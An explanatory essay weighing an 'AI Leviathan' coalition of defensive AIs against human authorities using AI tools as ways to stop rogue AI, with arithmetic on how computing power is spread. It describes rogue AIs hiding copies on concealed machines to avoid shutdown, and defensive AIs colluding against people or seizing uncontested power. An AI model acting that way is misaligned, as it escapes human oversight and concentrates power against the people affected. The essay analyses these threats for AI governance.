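A rogue AI running on hidden machines has no account that anyone can freeze. One proposal is a permanent coalition of AIs strong enough to find and stop it. With human help, the AIs would pool their power to restrain any AI that tried to dominate the rest. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks calls this an "AI Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, in which people give up power to a common authority in return for protection.

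Members of a standing coalition would have a duty to act, so they wouldn't each wait for another to volunteer. They would combine their strength, and they could agree on a response before an attack began. The coalition would still have to notice the rogue, and it could believe a false accusation.

The crowd's strength as a check would depend on how evenly power is spread. Suppose one AI controls 40% of all computing power and six others control 10% each. Together the six outmatch it by 60 to 40, but if two of them stay out, the sides are equal. If one AI has more than half, even a coalition of all the others is weaker. Small bands of people have long united against would-be tyrants, helped by weapons that let a weak person kill a strong one, but an AI with many hidden copies may be much harder to disable.

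AISafety.info's *Why can't we just use a friendly AI to stop bad AIs?* lists two requirements for defensive AIs. People must be able to align them reliably, which nobody yet knows how to do, and the AIs must keep a strong advantage over any unaligned AI. That advantage depends partly on whether the technology favors defense and partly on how much performance the defenders sacrifice to be safe.

A crowd that succeeded as a check would also be dangerous. AISafety.info warns that a coordinated group of defensive AIs might end up with uncontested power. The group could then permanently prevent misaligned AI from causing ruin, but only through an extreme concentration of power. If its members shared a flaw or colluded against people, no crowd would be left to check them.

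The main alternative is to leave enforcement to human authorities that use AI tools. Police and regulators can use AI to look for rogues, and courts can order a cloud provider to hand over records or close an account. An owner who thinks the authorities have suspended the wrong agent can appeal. These authorities have the power to enforce their decisions and a trusted way to judge accusations, but they are slow, and a rogue may operate in a country that won't cooperate with them.

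Human control doesn't remove the danger of concentrated power either. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* warns that political leaders could use AI surveillance and law enforcement to entrench themselves. A military AI loyal to one leader would not mutiny over unlawful orders, as human soldiers might.

Human authorities with AI tools still look like the better choice for dealing with rogues inside companies and on the open internet. Most of the harm there is limited enough for people to learn from mistakes, and voters or courts can remove officials who abuse their powers. Authorizing defensive agents in advance to impose short, reversible pauses would make up for some of the delay in waiting for humans to act.

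The case for a Leviathan is strongest in a contest for control of the world, where a few hours might decide the outcome. But an error in its alignment would also do the most damage there, and nobody can yet verify that such a coalition is aligned. Until someone can, it seems safer to have several defensive AIs that are built on different models and answer to different authorities, each with narrow powers that people can revoke. They would be weaker than a single coalition, and a rogue that needed only a few hours might still beat them.
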